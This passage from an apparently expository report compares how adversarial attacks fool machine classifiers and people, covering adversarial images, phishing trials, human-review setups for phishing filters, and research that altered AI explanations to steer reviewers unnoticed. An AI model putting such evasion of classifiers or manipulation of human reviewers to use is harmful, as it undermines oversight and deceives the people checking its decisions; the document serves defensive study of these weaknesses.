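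These experiments show that an attacker can find weaknesses in human choices automatically, without a theory of what those weaknesses are. We can infer less from them about important decisions, because participants could win or lose only small amounts and the adversary controlled all the evidence they had. The attack also needs data on how people behave. In simulations, an adversary trained against a standard mathematical model of learning was tested on a model of human behaviour, and it got that model to choose the target only 58% of the time.

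### Images made to fool machines

The tiny pixel changes that ruined the medical classifiers' accuracy can also affect people, though much less. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) adapted vision programs to imitate the early stages of human sight, then altered images in ways that fooled many of the programs at once. The alterations also influenced how people classified the images when they had little time to look. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) also found that subtle changes designed to mislead machines can shift people's judgements.

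A shift in average judgements is much less severe than the complete failure of the medical classifiers. But it shows that people and machines respond to some of the same features, so their mistakes on altered images may be partly related.

Researchers disagree about whether people can predict how a machine will misread an image, which would help those who check its decisions. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could anticipate a machine's labels for many kinds of misleading images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement between people and machines to educated guesses based on features such as colour, and to the small number of answers participants could choose from. Agreement fell to near chance in experiments that controlled for such factors.

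### Where people are harder to fool

The table compares a typical classifier with a typical person. The entries are judgements based on the experiments in this and earlier sections, since no study has tested all seven points together.

| | Classifier | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of probing | Low if the attacker can see verdicts or build a copy | Higher, because each test may make someone suspicious |
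| One trick works on all | Yes, wherever the same classifier is in use | No, people fall for different things |
| Consistency | Usually gives the same input the same verdict | Varies between people and from day to day |
| Asking for more information | Only through checks its designers built in | Can phone the sender or ask for a document |
| Common sense about odd inputs | Often poor | Usually good, if the oddity is visible |
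| Fatigue | None | More mistakes late in a long task |
| Learning from error | Retraining helps all users at once, but attackers can poison it | Often slow, and each person learns separately |

Different things deceive different people, which protects some decisions better than others. In an experiment with 112 participants, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) found that a cue that made one person suspicious could persuade another. If each loan applicant faces a different loan officer, a story that convinces one officer may fail with the next, but a trick that beats a shared scoring model can work repeatedly.

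But a phisher who wants to get into a company's network may need only one employee to make a mistake. If each of 100 employees has a 1.8% chance of clicking, as with the password email in San Diego, the chance that at least one of them clicks is 84%.

Inconsistency also gives an attacker more chances. A filter that blocks a message today will normally block the same message tomorrow. An employee with an 8% chance of falling for each phishing email has a 57% chance of falling for at least one in ten. A tired employee's lapses may also be predictable, as they were in the attention task, unlike the deliberate random switching in Dritsoula and colleagues' model.

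People learn quickly only if they find out that they were wrong. An employee who clicks on a simulated phishing email finds out at once, but the San Diego trial still showed little improvement. An interviewer who believes a liar may never learn of the mistake.

A person's greatest advantage is that they can look for evidence the attacker does not control. A payroll clerk who receives an email about an executive's new bank account can phone the executive on a known number. The lie detection experiments and most phishing experiments don't let participants make such checks, so they probably underestimate how well careful people detect deception when they have time to check, and may overestimate how well people do when they have a full inbox and are not expecting a test.

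### Putting a person in charge of the final decision

The effect of human review depends on what the reviewer sees and which decisions the reviewer can change. We can compare several arrangements using Winokur and colleagues' figures if we assume that people and the best classifier make mistakes independently. The last column also assumes an attack that hides every phishing email from the classifier but makes no difference to a reader, as invisible characters inside words might.

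| Who can block an email | Phishing caught | Legitimate mail blocked | Phishing caught under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Person alone | 75% | 11% | 75% |
| Either one | 99% | 14% | 75% |
| Only both together | 71% | 0.3% | 0% |

A person who reads every email and can block any of them limits the damage when the classifier fails, but also produces more false positives. In the last arrangement, the person reviews only the emails the classifier has flagged and releases those that look legitimate. This rescues legitimate mail but catches less phishing than the classifier alone. It also gives no protection against the attack, because the person never sees the emails that got past the classifier. Similarly, the Dutch analysts who worked with SyRI could drop a case the model had wrongly flagged, but did not see the cases it had missed.

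Assuming that people and software make mistakes independently is optimistic, since the forged tumours deceived both the radiologists and the software. In such cases the reviewer needs other evidence, such as a new scan.

Human review is even weaker if the reviewer sees only the machine's output, such as the faulty reasons the models generated in Roy and colleagues' hiring experiment.

An attacker can also target the reviewer directly. Researchers have modelled how people combine an AI system's recommendation with its explanation, then used the model to alter the explanations, much as Dezfouli and colleagues trained their adversary. In experiments on several tasks, the altered explanations moved people toward the decisions the researchers had chosen, and participants often noticed nothing unusual. *Position* (2025), a review of decisions that people make with AI advice, argues that tests of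 such systems should include the person making the decision, and describes an attack that depends on timing.

A reviewer who is supposed to catch the machine's mistakes therefore needs the original material, evidence from another source, and enough time to use both. It also helps if the reviewer writes down an opinion before seeing the machine's verdict, so that the verdict cannot influence it. All this costs money, so an organisation may be able to afford it only for its most serious decisions and a random sample of the rest.

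The San Diego researchers recommended relying less on employees' judgement to stop phishing. According to HR Dive, they suggested two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, and password managers that work only on the correct domain. Such a password manager will not fill in the password if one letter of the web address is wrong, even if the employee doesn't notice the error.
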